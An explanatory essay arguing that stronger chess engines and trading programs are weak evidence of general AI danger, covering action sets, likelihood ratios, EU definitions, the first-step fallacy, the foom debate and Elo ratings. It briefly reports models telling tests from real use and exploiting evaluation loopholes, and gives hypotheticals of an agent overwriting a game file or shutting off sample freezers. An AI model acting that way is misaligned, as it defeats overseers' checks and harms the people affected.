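# Why better chess engines and trading systems do not by themselves signal general danger from AI

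## What separates narrow software from general systems

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. A trading program buys and sells on a financial market without a person approving each order. Programmers have improved both for decades, and the best chess engines now play far better than any human. Many people conclude from such gains that artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming dangerous in general.

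Whether a machine that beats every human at one hard task will succeed at others depends on what inputs it can take, what outputs it can produce, and whether it improved at anything else when its score went up. Headlines about the machine rarely include these facts. Its success can still lead people to expect more, partly because they use the word "AI" for chess engines, trading programs and chatbots alike.

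*Narrow software* is a program built or trained for one task or a few similar ones, so the task determines its inputs and outputs. A *general-purpose system* performs many distinct tasks competently, including some that nobody specifically built it for. A *capability gain* is a measured improvement in how well a system does a task. A system's *action set* is everything it can do to the world, such as making legal moves, placing market orders or running commands on a computer. *General danger* is the possibility of serious harm in many domains, in ways that the system's task does not determine in advance. *Local harm* stays within the domain where the system acts, though it may be very large.

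### How a chess engine and a trading program work

A chess engine receives the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few details such as which side may still castle, and it returns a move. In the protocol most engines use, the move is a string of four or five characters. For example, "e2e4" means that the piece on e2 goes to e4.

A chess engine chooses a move by search and evaluation. It lists the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, building a tree of possible continuations. It cannot follow them all to the end of the game, so at some depth it stops and scores each position, usually in pawns, with +1.0 meaning that White is about a pawn ahead. It then works back up the tree, keeping the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move, because it assumes each side will choose its best move.

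Suppose White has two candidate moves, A and B. Black can answer A with replies worth +0.1 or +0.4 to White and will choose the lower, so A is worth +0.1. The first reply to B that the engine checks is worth −2.0. That already makes B worse than A, so the engine can drop B without looking at Black's other replies. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. With 35 or so legal moves per position, a search six single moves ahead reaches about 1.8 billion final positions. Pruning cuts that to about 86,000 if the engine checks moves in the best possible order.

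Programmers used to write the rules for evaluating chess positions by hand (a knight is worth about three pawns, a rook about five, and an exposed king lowers the score). Leading engines now use a neural network, whose many adjustable numbers are tuned by training on a very large set of positions. They combine this learned evaluation with a great deal of calculation.

A chess engine gets stronger when it searches deeper, prunes more efficiently, evaluates positions more accurately, or runs on a faster computer. None of these improvements expands what it can output. The strongest engine still chooses from the same legal moves as a beginner, and no known position has more than 218 of them.

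A trading program has the same basic structure. It takes in market data, which includes the prices and quantities at which others offer to buy and sell, and the latest trades. It turns the data into a forecast or an estimate of value, checks the result against limits set by its owner, and sends orders. Each order specifies a security, whether to buy or sell, a quantity and usually a price. The program can also cancel or amend its orders, but it can do little else.

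One common type of trading program, the market maker, illustrates the loop. If it estimates that a share is worth $100.00, it offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01, and its owner earns two cents a share when both orders go through. If it has bought more than it has sold, it lowers both prices slightly, which makes its next sale more likely and its next purchase less likely. A better version estimates the value more accurately or has a faster connection, but its output is still buy and sell orders.

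A trading system can do more harm than a chess engine, which can only lose a game. A market contains other people's money and programs that react to its orders, so a flood of bad orders can ruin a firm or deepen a crash. The fixed action set limits the kinds of things the program can do, but not how much damage they can cause. This harm is local even when it is large, because its route is known beforehand. It spreads through prices and orders, and an exchange can halt trading to stop it.

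### Performance, breadth and autonomy

Developers build general-purpose systems differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes the stages. Developers first train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which gives it a broad base of information. They then refine it, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Finally, they combine the *model* with other components into a *system* that people can use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that includes a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

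The actions available to an AI system depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. In a chat window, a model can only produce text for a person to read. Additional software can let the same model plan, run commands and work on a computer for hours. Bengio and colleagues call a system an AI agent when it can act in the world with limited human oversight. Turning a chat system into an agent may require no change to the model.

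It helps to distinguish performance, breadth and autonomy. Performance is how well a system does a task, breadth is how many distinct tasks it can do, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person's approval. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building smarter-than-human general AI, makes a similar division into intelligence, generality and autonomy, and places the great danger where all three are high. Others dispute Aguirre's view of the danger, but the division is still useful because the properties can vary independently, as they do in these four cases.

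| System | Performance | Breadth | Autonomy | Action set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above any human | One game | Plays whole games unaided | Legal moves |
| Trading program | Varies; faster than any human | One market or a few | Trades for hours without approval | Orders, changes, cancellations |
| Chatbot | Uneven; expert on some tasks | Many tasks | Responds when a user writes | Text for a person to read |
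| AI agent on a computer | Uneven; expert on some tasks | Many tasks | Works through long tasks with little supervision | Whatever its access to the computer permits |

A trading program already has a good deal of autonomy, more than a chatbot, but nobody thinks it will move on to writing malware. A machine with autonomy but no breadth can do one kind of damage quickly. A chess engine performs about as well at its task as any machine does at anything, and further gains would improve its performance without adding autonomy or breadth.

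A system can be general in the sense that matters here and still be bad at many things. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the leading general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning that they do well on expert-level science questions but fail at some tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in an image.

Formally, a language model has a fixed action set, as a chess engine does, because at each step it picks one word or fragment of a word from a fixed list. But a chess move can only change a chess position, whereas the effect of a piece of text depends on who or what receives it. A person may act on it, or a computer may run it as a command. A command can install another program, which can then do things that were not possible before. An agent with a command line can therefore enlarge its own action set, which a chess engine cannot do by playing moves.

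### Three things that may be unpredictable

People who call AI unpredictable may mean that they can't predict the system's next action, the skills it will acquire, or the means it will use. Only the first fully applies to a chess engine.

Hardly anyone can predict a top chess engine's next move in a hard position; a person who always could would play as well as the engine. Aguirre claims more broadly that the actions of AI systems cannot be reliably predicted, because the systems learn to reach goals without explicit instructions. That description fits a narrow program that learned the board game Go as well as it fits a chatbot. In a game, however, this unpredictability is harmless, because a spectator who cannot guess the move still knows that it will be legal and that the engine will beat its human opponent. The engine's results even become easier to predict as it improves, although its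 moves become harder for people to predict.

General systems can develop abilities that nobody expected. Bengio and colleagues call these "emergent capabilities" and describe them as hard to predict even with full knowledge of how a model was trained. The problem barely arises for a chess engine. More training on chess positions is meant to improve its judgement of chess positions, and if another ability did form inside the network, the engine would have no output through which to use it. A model trained on a large share of the internet's text, by contrast, is exposed to medicine, law, programming and fraud, and its developers have to test it to find out which of these skills it has picked up. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so the tests could miss dangerous capabilities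 before release.

Narrow software and general systems also differ in the means they can use to pursue a goal. A chess engine can try to win only by playing moves. An AI agent with a command line and the same goal could play good moves itself, download a chess engine and copy its moves, or overwrite the file that stores the position. The instruction "win the game" permits all of these, though whoever wrote it probably thought of only one. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for environments with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way a system might be used. A computer with an internet connection is such an environment. A chessboard has an astronomical number of possible positions, but it is not open-ended in any sense that matters for safety.

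Narrow software can also misbehave in ways its owner never asked for. A trading program that learns by trial and error might learn to place large orders and cancel them a moment later, because doing so pushes the price in a profitable direction. Market regulators in many countries forbid this. However, the unexpected behavior consists of orders and cancellations, which the people who monitor the market already know to check.

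General danger, as defined above, depends mostly on new skills and on means. A stronger chess engine's moves are harder for its opponents to predict, but the engine gains no new skills outside chess and no new means.

### The inference as a likelihood ratio

All this can go into a short calculation. Whether a piece of news counts as evidence for a claim depends on two probabilities: how likely the news would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

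odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that general danger from AI is near. The person then learns that the best chess engine has become stronger again. Engines have improved so steadily that this person would have put the chance of such news at 95% whether or not general danger were near. The likelihood ratio is 95/95, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the probability stays at 10%.

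Now suppose we learn that a system has improved across many unrelated tasks, and that its developers neither planned nor expected most of the improvement. Say the chance of this is 60% if general danger is near and 20% if it is not. The evidence is three times as likely in the first case, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, and the probability that general danger is near rises from 10% to 25%.

The calculation is the same even if the engine's gain is the more impressive of the two, took more work, and is larger by any measure that chess players care about. A halt in engine progress would not be reassuring either, because on these numbers a halt has a 5% chance either way, so the ratio is again 1.

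The two 95% figures may not be exactly equal. Faster chips help both chess engines and general-purpose systems, so a gain in chess is perhaps slightly more likely in a world where general danger is near. If the probability of a gain is 97% in that world and 95% otherwise, the 10% estimate rises to 10.2%. Twenty such gains would raise it to about 14% if they were independent, but they are not, because the same faster chips lie behind many of them. Anyone can also measure chip progress directly, and once it is known, the next chess result adds little or no evidence.

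The other pair of numbers is also open to dispute, and that dispute is more substantial. A sceptic who thinks broad test scores are weak evidence about real harm might put the chances at 60% and 50%. The ratio is then 1.2, which raises the 10% to just under 12%. So someone can accept that narrow gains are weak evidence without treating every broad gain as an alarm.

A chess engine's improvement, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but it may have a different one when combined with other facts. Suppose the improvement came from a new learning method (the procedure that produces a trained system, not the system itself) that works on many other problems without modification. Someone might find that fact twice as likely if general danger is near than if it is not, which would raise the 10% to about 18%. The ratio might also differ if the strong chess player were a general-purpose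 system with no special training in chess. In both cases, people notice the method or system because of the chess result, but the likelihood ratio comes from what they learn about that method or system.

### Where official texts draw the line

The distinction between narrow and general AI is older than the current debate, and official bodies now rely on it. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a model or system "designed to perform only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", and playing chess is one of their three examples. Their assessment is about general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. They define a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The definition shows which systems the experts had in mind, though it cannot establish what will happen.

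The line between narrow and general systems is sometimes blurred. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of diverse biological molecules as general-purpose, even though biology may seem like a single domain, because people can adapt these models to other tasks. For example, a model trained to predict protein structure can also be used to predict how proteins interact or to design certain small molecules. A model's original training task is therefore an imperfect guide to its breadth.

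The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but gives companies no test for either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) supply an indicative test, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion adjustable numbers on a large amount of data. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality. It says it emphasizes language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

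The guidelines give the example of a model trained specifically to play chess or video games, using 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. It still falls outside the definition. The first reason is that it generates no text, speech, images or video, and its narrow range of tasks then "confirms" the result. A model of weather patterns falls outside the definition for the same reasons.

A speech transcription model of the same size produces text, so it passes both parts of the test, but the European Commission excludes it if it can only transcribe speech competently. Models that only sharpen images or only generate music are excluded for the same reason. Conversely, a model below the threshold still counts if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well. The Commission's *General FAQ* therefore describes the test as "not an absolute rule".

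The guidelines contain no trading example. A model that takes in market data and outputs only orders would presumably be classed with the chess and weather models, since it produces none of the listed outputs and performs a narrow set of tasks. A trading firm that built its software around a large language model could not assume that the language model would be classed the same way.

The AI Act has a further tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a general-purpose model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model that only plays chess could be trained with 10²⁶ operations, and play better than any before it, and still fall outside this tier because it is not general-purpose. The Commission's reading is not binding (only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one), and it covers only the duties of companies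 that provide general-purpose models. A program outside those duties can still do harm in its own field.

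## Arguments about what success at games shows

European regulators can leave a chess model outside their rules for general-purpose AI because a program can play chess well without being able to do anything else. In the 1950s, some of the founders of AI expected that playing chess well would require broader intelligence.

### From the 1958 expectation to Deep Blue

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity.

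Newell, Shaw and Simon made a sensible guess when they extended to machines a rule that worked for humans, that someone who plays chess well can also do many other things. Every chess player anyone had met was human, and people learn chess with the same mind they use for reading, cooking and arguing, so a stranger who plays well can almost certainly also follow a recipe.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) collected forecasts by Simon and his colleagues. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. A year later he and his colleagues wrote, based on their experience with logic and chess, that the theorem and the music would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Their chess program played legally but poorly, and in its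 last official game, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But the program lacked the generality that had been expected to come with such skill. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, point out in their handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not even play checkers, let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery. They compare such programs to bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does, while a human can learn to do both by watching them.

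The expectation of 1958 was, in effect, that any machine that played excellent chess would have something like general intelligence. Deep Blue played excellent chess without such intelligence, and this one case is enough to show that excellent chess does not require it. The case does not refute the weaker claim that work on chess might produce ideas that help with other problems.

### The first-step fallacy

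Dreyfus doubted the inference from success at games to general ability long before any machine played chess well. He saw a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" across the whole field. In 1956, a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. By his account, the only improvement nine years later was that machines could play on the full board, though badly. In translation, a researcher built a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and five government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years without getting good translations.

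The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained why translation researchers had believed that a working system was close. They had quickly solved a large number of problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. People in almost any field usually do the easy parts first, so the share of problems already solved is a poor guide to the work that remains.

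Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that all work on computer intelligence moves along one line towards true AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get higher, but climbing trees can't take it past the treetop.

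In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the monkey story and lists the same mistake as the first of four fallacies, the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. A summary of a talk she gave, in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), describes the fallacy as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards domain-general AI. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people had publicly described as steps towards general AI. Following Dreyfus, she names common sense as the obstacle this view overlooks.

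Two other items on Mitchell's list help explain why games in particular mislead people. The first is the assumption that what is hard for us is hard in general. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which built the Go program AlphaGo, described Go as among "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging. She cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's observation that charades, which children play, requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. The second is the habit of describing programs in words for human thought. AlphaGo's lead researcher said of one match that the program "thought it would win" only near the end. People who hear that a machine thinks may well assume it has the other abilities of thinking people.

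Dreyfus's case has held up badly as a forecast about chess. He attributed the stall to human ways of handling information that he believed digital computers could not reproduce, and he concluded that the harder activities would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. Deeper search, better evaluation and faster chips proved to be enough for chess. His contemporaries were also harsh. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

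Dreyfus and Simon both assumed that championship chess would require some of what goes on in a human player. Deep Blue proved them both wrong about that. Its success also supported Dreyfus's logic, because general intelligence did not follow from that first step.

People who cite the fallacy sometimes forget that a particular early success may still lead to the goal, even though it does not prove that the goal can be reached. Monkeys climbing trees and engineers building rockets both gain height, and an observer needs to know something about their methods to tell which of them might reach the moon.

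### Few-shot learning and the AI effect

GPT-3 is the weakest example in Mitchell's list of false first steps. It could do few-shot learning, in which a user types a few worked examples of a task, such as three English sentences with their French translations, then adds a fourth sentence, and the model translates it without further training. A user could therefore give GPT-3 a new task by writing another paragraph, whereas engineers would have had to write new rules, a new evaluation and perhaps a new search to make Deep Blue play checkers.

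GPT-3's gain in breadth looks like a real step. Larger language models of the same general kind became today's general-purpose systems, while better chess engines still only played chess. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, a person could have told the two cases apart by asking what else each system could do, without settling any question about common sense.

Mitchell's paper warns of shortcut learning, in which a network picks up statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons and then fails on unfamiliar cases. She also complains that researchers name benchmarks after broad abilities, such as reading comprehension, but test only limited versions of them. A model might therefore look broadly capable because it has learned many shortcuts. Bengio and colleagues were still describing uneven abilities in 2026, which fits this worry. A system that answers expert questions but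 miscounts objects has not learned skills in the order a person would.

The worry about shortcuts matters less for judging danger than for the science of intelligence. If a model writes working malware, the harm is the same whether or not it used shortcuts to do so. Shortcuts would matter if they failed often enough to make the model useless outside its tests, but that is less likely the wider the range of ordinary work people get done with it. Mitchell's judgement that deep learning systems often cannot carry what they learn to new tasks also dates from mid-2021 and concerned earlier systems than those now in use.

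Another reply is that the sceptics show the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky report this complaint and give the example of chess, which people considered the epitome of intelligence until Deep Blue won. If sceptics discount every task a machine has solved, no achievement can count as progress, and the charge of a first-step fallacy becomes impossible to refute.

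But people can have good reasons to stop treating a task as a sign of general intelligence. Before 1997, nobody had seen championship chess played without a general mind behind it. Once a computer had done it, it would have been odd to keep treating chess as proof of such a mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that even the researchers who complain about this change in standards agree that something important was missing from the AI of the time.

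Whether a critic has moved the goalposts depends on what the critic said beforehand. A critic who held that chess needs no general intelligence was consistent in staying unimpressed by Deep Blue. But one who said in 2010 that what AI lacked was the ability to take on tasks without being rebuilt for them, and who now dismisses language models as mere statistics, needs to explain the apparent inconsistency. "Common sense" is a poor test because critics can always say that a machine does not really have it. Charades is a better one because two people could agree in advance on what a machine would have to do to win.

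### Does breadth make a system unpredictable?

The arguments so far concern how much a game victory shows about general ability, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Deep Blue to explain why a general system would pose a new kind of safety problem.

Chess has far too many positions for Deep Blue's programmers to have written down a move for each one. Even if they had, the program would have played only as well as they did, which was much worse than Kasparov. To build a player stronger than themselves, they had to give up predicting its moves. They could still be confident that those moves would lead towards positions that are wins under the rules of chess.

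Deep Blue's programmers also knew that its effects would be confined to the chessboard. If it won by sacrificing its queen, or by a manoeuvre that no human had ever tried, the only side effects were further chess positions, and nobody cared about the loss of a queen in itself. The aim of winning under the rules therefore covered everything about the outcome that mattered to anyone.

A general AI system, unlike a chess engine, can damage things that its goal leaves out. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut the electricity bill of a research building. The agent could lower the bill by negotiating a cheaper contract, dimming the corridor lights at night, or turning off the freezers that hold ten years of tissue samples. The company knows the agent's goal, just as IBM's programmers knew Deep Blue's, but the goal leaves out most of what the company values, and the agent can affect those things.

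Engineers usually deal with side effects by imagining them in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a nuclear reactor, whose designers think through failing valves and rising temperatures and make each event harmless. A toaster's designer thinks about bread, so someone who puts cloth in the toaster may start a fire. This method requires a list of the situations a system will face, and no such list exists for a system that operates across thousands of contexts, including some that no human has yet met.

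The designers of a general AI would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, roughly as whatever does not harm people, and leave the system to work out those consequences. Inspectors could not test the system in every situation, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this is uncomfortable, and compare it to an engineer who does not know whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. They call the problem "qualitatively different" from the safety of a narrow system.

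Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the decisions of a system smarter than any human. Someone who could always predict a chess engine's moves would play as well as the engine. Likewise, anyone who could always predict the smarter system's decisions would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any human.

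Yampolskiy's proof that perfect prediction is impossible does little to show that general systems are more dangerous than chess engines. It applies equally to Deep Blue, which Yampolskiy himself uses as an illustration, remarking that its developers could predict only that it would try to win. A property that chess engines and general systems share cannot be what makes general systems more dangerous. The proof also does not rule out imperfect prediction, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

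Yampolskiy cites the argument that even a system less competent than a human may surprise people if it works in a rich domain and searches parts of it that people rarely explore. Human psychology is such a domain, because it is complicated and people keep finding new ways to exploit it. There is less room for surprise in a well-understood domain. For example, no machine, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. On this account, the surprise comes largely from the domain and only partly from the system.

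Breadth alone does not make a system unpredictable. A spreadsheet is useful for payrolls, football leagues and wedding plans, but its behavior is predictable because the user chooses every step. Breadth becomes a problem when the system also chooses its own means and can affect things that its stated aim does not mention. An agent that manages a building does both, while a chatbot that only drafts letters is broad but can affect few such things.

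Developers can respond by shrinking the action set again. If the building agent can change the lights but has no access to the freezers, the company has recovered part of the assurance that Deep Blue's programmers had. But the restriction makes the agent less useful, since people want general agents largely for jobs that nobody has specified in detail, and whoever sets the permissions has to think of the freezers in advance.

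The contrast with narrow software is also less sharp than the chess example suggests. A trading program can face a market unlike any its designers imagined, and they know only that any failure will involve placing or cancelling orders. It sits between a chess engine, whose situations and outputs are both fixed, and an agent with a command line, which has no fixed set of either. "Qualitatively different" fairly describes the two ends of that range, but it is less obviously right for systems in the middle.

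Deep Blue's programmers also had an advantage unrelated to the system's narrow scope, because the rules of chess define winning exactly. Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases people know the overall goal only abstractly, such as making the world better. Developers of general systems also shape behaviour through training instead of writing the aim into the program. They may therefore be less certain of both the system's aim and where it will act, and limiting its access would not resolve the uncertainty about its aim.

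### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a new version of its Go program, which revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Since 2008 they had disagreed about whether a single AI system might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson's later post *Foom Update* describes foom as a system that starts out weak and within days or weeks becomes more capable than all humans and all other computers combined.

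The original AlphaGo learned partly from the games of human experts, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and trained by self-play, without human games or hand-designed features of Go. It passed the best humans after three days and became the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called this "an element of evidence" for his side of the debate with Robin Hanson. He also wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", so neither man was claiming that strength at Go was itself a sign of general ability.

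Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that the program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Nobody disputed this, but it is doubtful how far the result applies beyond Go. A commenter under the post said that Go suits such a method because both players see everything, chance plays no part, the legal moves are known, and the winner is always clear. A computer can therefore generate millions of perfectly realistic games from the rules alone, but it cannot generate facts about the world in the same way. Another commenter said that nobody could deduce facts about China from personal experience without hearing or reading what others know, and that a general AI would be in the same position.

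Yudkowsky foresaw this objection. He replied that humans took centuries to learn Go even though they had the complete rules. He also challenged his opponents, fairly, to state explicitly their assumption that the real world contains knowledge machines cannot absorb quickly. However, DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see everything, began its training from human games, which suggests that Go's convenient features did matter.

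Hanson argued that architecture, the basic design of a system, matters less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky inferred that a program without human-like generality ought to depend on these at least as heavily. So if Hanson were right, a single laboratory with a simple design should not have been able to get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson denied that his theory implied this. He answered that computer science has long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than any human, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, makes superhuman predictions with simple mathematics. Architecture matters a great deal within such a tool. Broad competence is different, because programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and their work is to manage the complications. He considered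 AlphaGo Zero one more good tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or close to the last. He thought the complexity of systems that are already broad, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

Yudkowsky saw Go as a small sample of what intelligence in general is like, while Hanson saw it as a sample of what tools are like, and he had expected more tools. A commenter in an earlier forum thread, *[Link] AlphaGo*, had objected that Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for the first AlphaGo "proves too much". When programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess, people could just as easily have said that searching through many combinations was the foundation of intelligence and that the rest was engineering.

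The last premise concerns the speed of progress. Yudkowsky wrote that in two years Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. Because they did this without improving their own design, he argued, something that looks like foom does not even require self-improvement. Hanson answered that the relevant speed is how fast one system improves relative to the whole world, across a range of tasks about as wide as the economy. Averaged over all those tasks, progress had been slow, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Quick gains on one task are common, and the first program to sort a long list, for example, was superhuman at that task from the start.

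How far AlphaGo Zero should have moved a neutral reader depends on how likely such a result was under each theory. As an invented example, suppose it had a 75% chance under Yudkowsky's theory and a 50% chance under Hanson's, which allows for an occasional powerful tool. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a reader who started undecided would move to 60% for Yudkowsky. If the chance under Hanson's theory were only 15%, the ratio would be 5 and she would move to 83%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how likely the result was under Hanson's theory, and no further success at Go could have settled that. Hanson conceded that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

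### What language models added

Language models were a better test because they are broad, and the two theories had led people to expect different things from the first broad systems.

| Question | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | What happened with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does breadth require? | A few deep ideas about design | Many tools in complex combinations | One fairly simple design, made much larger, handled many tasks |
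| How much does human knowledge matter? | A good design can largely replace it | It is essential | Developers trained the models on vast amounts of human writing |
| How far ahead is the leader? | Possibly very far | Not far | GPT-3 led for perhaps a year or two; later leads were smaller |
| What drives the gains? | Better algorithms, then self-improvement | Many small innovations and more hardware | Much more computation and data, with many refinements |

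Yudkowsky was closer to the truth than Hanson about the simplicity of the design. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, returned to Yudkowsky's post in 2020 and commented that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that a standard design with a great deal of computation had beaten many kinds of specialised programs without fine-tuning, and had improved a year later by getting bigger. He added that GPT-3 still fell short of the best results on many individual tasks. In *Foom Update*, Hanson accepted that the new systems used relatively simple architectures and performed very well on an "impressively wide range of tasks". This is hard to reconcile with his theory that breadth comes from combining many tools. The theory still has some support, because developers now connect language models to search engines, calculators and other programs. A model that uses a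 chess engine to choose its moves, for example, is a combination of tools.

The evidence about human knowledge favours Hanson. AlphaGo Zero improved by learning without human games, whereas language models became broad by training on as much human writing as their developers could collect. Nobody has trained a comparably broad system using only rules and self-play. Still, after first training language models on text, developers now refine them with reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo Zero used without any human examples.

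Competition between companies also fit Hanson's view better. He noted in *Foom Update* that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and he took this as weak evidence against one system far outstripping the rest. Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had a lead of one or two years, which is larger than Hanson's remark suggests but far smaller than the gap that foom would involve.

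General-purpose AI systems came from the same line of models as GPT-3, which was mediocre at a great many tasks, rather than from AlphaGo Zero, which was superb at Go alone. Anyone who ranked the two by how decisively they beat human opponents would have misjudged which was more important to watch.

Hanson's strongest point against foom was that the new models did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". That was a fair description of the systems he was discussing. Developers have since begun using their models to help build the next ones, so the argument against foom can no longer rely so heavily on this point.

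## The record of chess engine strength

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast a machine's abilities can grow. For most abilities, nobody has measurements that go back more than a few years, but hobbyists have run chess programs against each other and published the results as ratings since the 1980s.

### The Elo formula

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for human tournament players. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

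expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the expected score is 1/2, or 50%. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player should score 1/1.56, or 64%. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%.

Testers use the formula in reverse, running many games and finding the rating gap that would have predicted the total score. Schröder, in *Diary STC rating list*, reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, scored 64.0% over 27,000 games against other engines, winning 33%, drawing 62% and losing 5%. That score puts it about 100 points above them.

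The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction the same, so a rating means something only relative to the other players in its pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports ratings from a volunteer group that keeps several lists. Stockfish 18 has a rating of 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back rank start on shuffled squares, and 3829 on the list for another shuffled variant. A player rated 264 points above an opponent in the same pool should score 82%, but that prediction does not apply here because the two ratings are for the same program on separate lists.

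Another independent tester, Pohl (2026), rates Stockfish 18 at 3875 "Celo", or computer Elo. He uses this name because he thinks engine ratings have had no realistic human equivalent since engines became stronger than humans.

Draws reduce the rating gaps between the strongest engines. Suppose two engines draw 90% of their games and the stronger one wins all the rest. It scores 55%, which the formula converts to a gap of only 35 points, although the weaker engine never wins. One remedy is to exclude draws. In Schröder's test, Stockfish had 8,937 wins and 1,358 losses, and those games alone would give a gap of about 327 points instead of 100. A contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* calls this measure "Wilo", for wins and losses, and notes that it keeps gains from shrinking when engines have more time per move.

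To reduce draws, Pohl starts games from openings that already favour White. Even so, 63% of the 39,000 games on his list were draws, and Black won only 41 games. An engine moves up this list by winning more often as White and drawing more often as Black.

Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that draws set a ceiling on ratings. Friedel, who co-founded the chess software company ChessBase, believes chess is a draw with best play. If so, a strong enough engine could always get a draw, and he estimates that this happens at around 4000 points. That number can't mean much, since 16 engines are already above 4000 on Banks's Fischer random list. But if Friedel is right that chess is a draw, some ceiling must exist, and a slowdown near the top might be due more to the game than to the programmers.

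### From beginner to past the world champion

In 1957 an IBM engineer, Alex Bernstein, built a program that could play a whole game, taking about eight minutes a move. Programs of that period played like beginners. By the early 1980s Belle, a machine with hardware built for chess, had reached master strength. Deep Thought, which its builders later developed into Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 but lost to Kasparov the following year.

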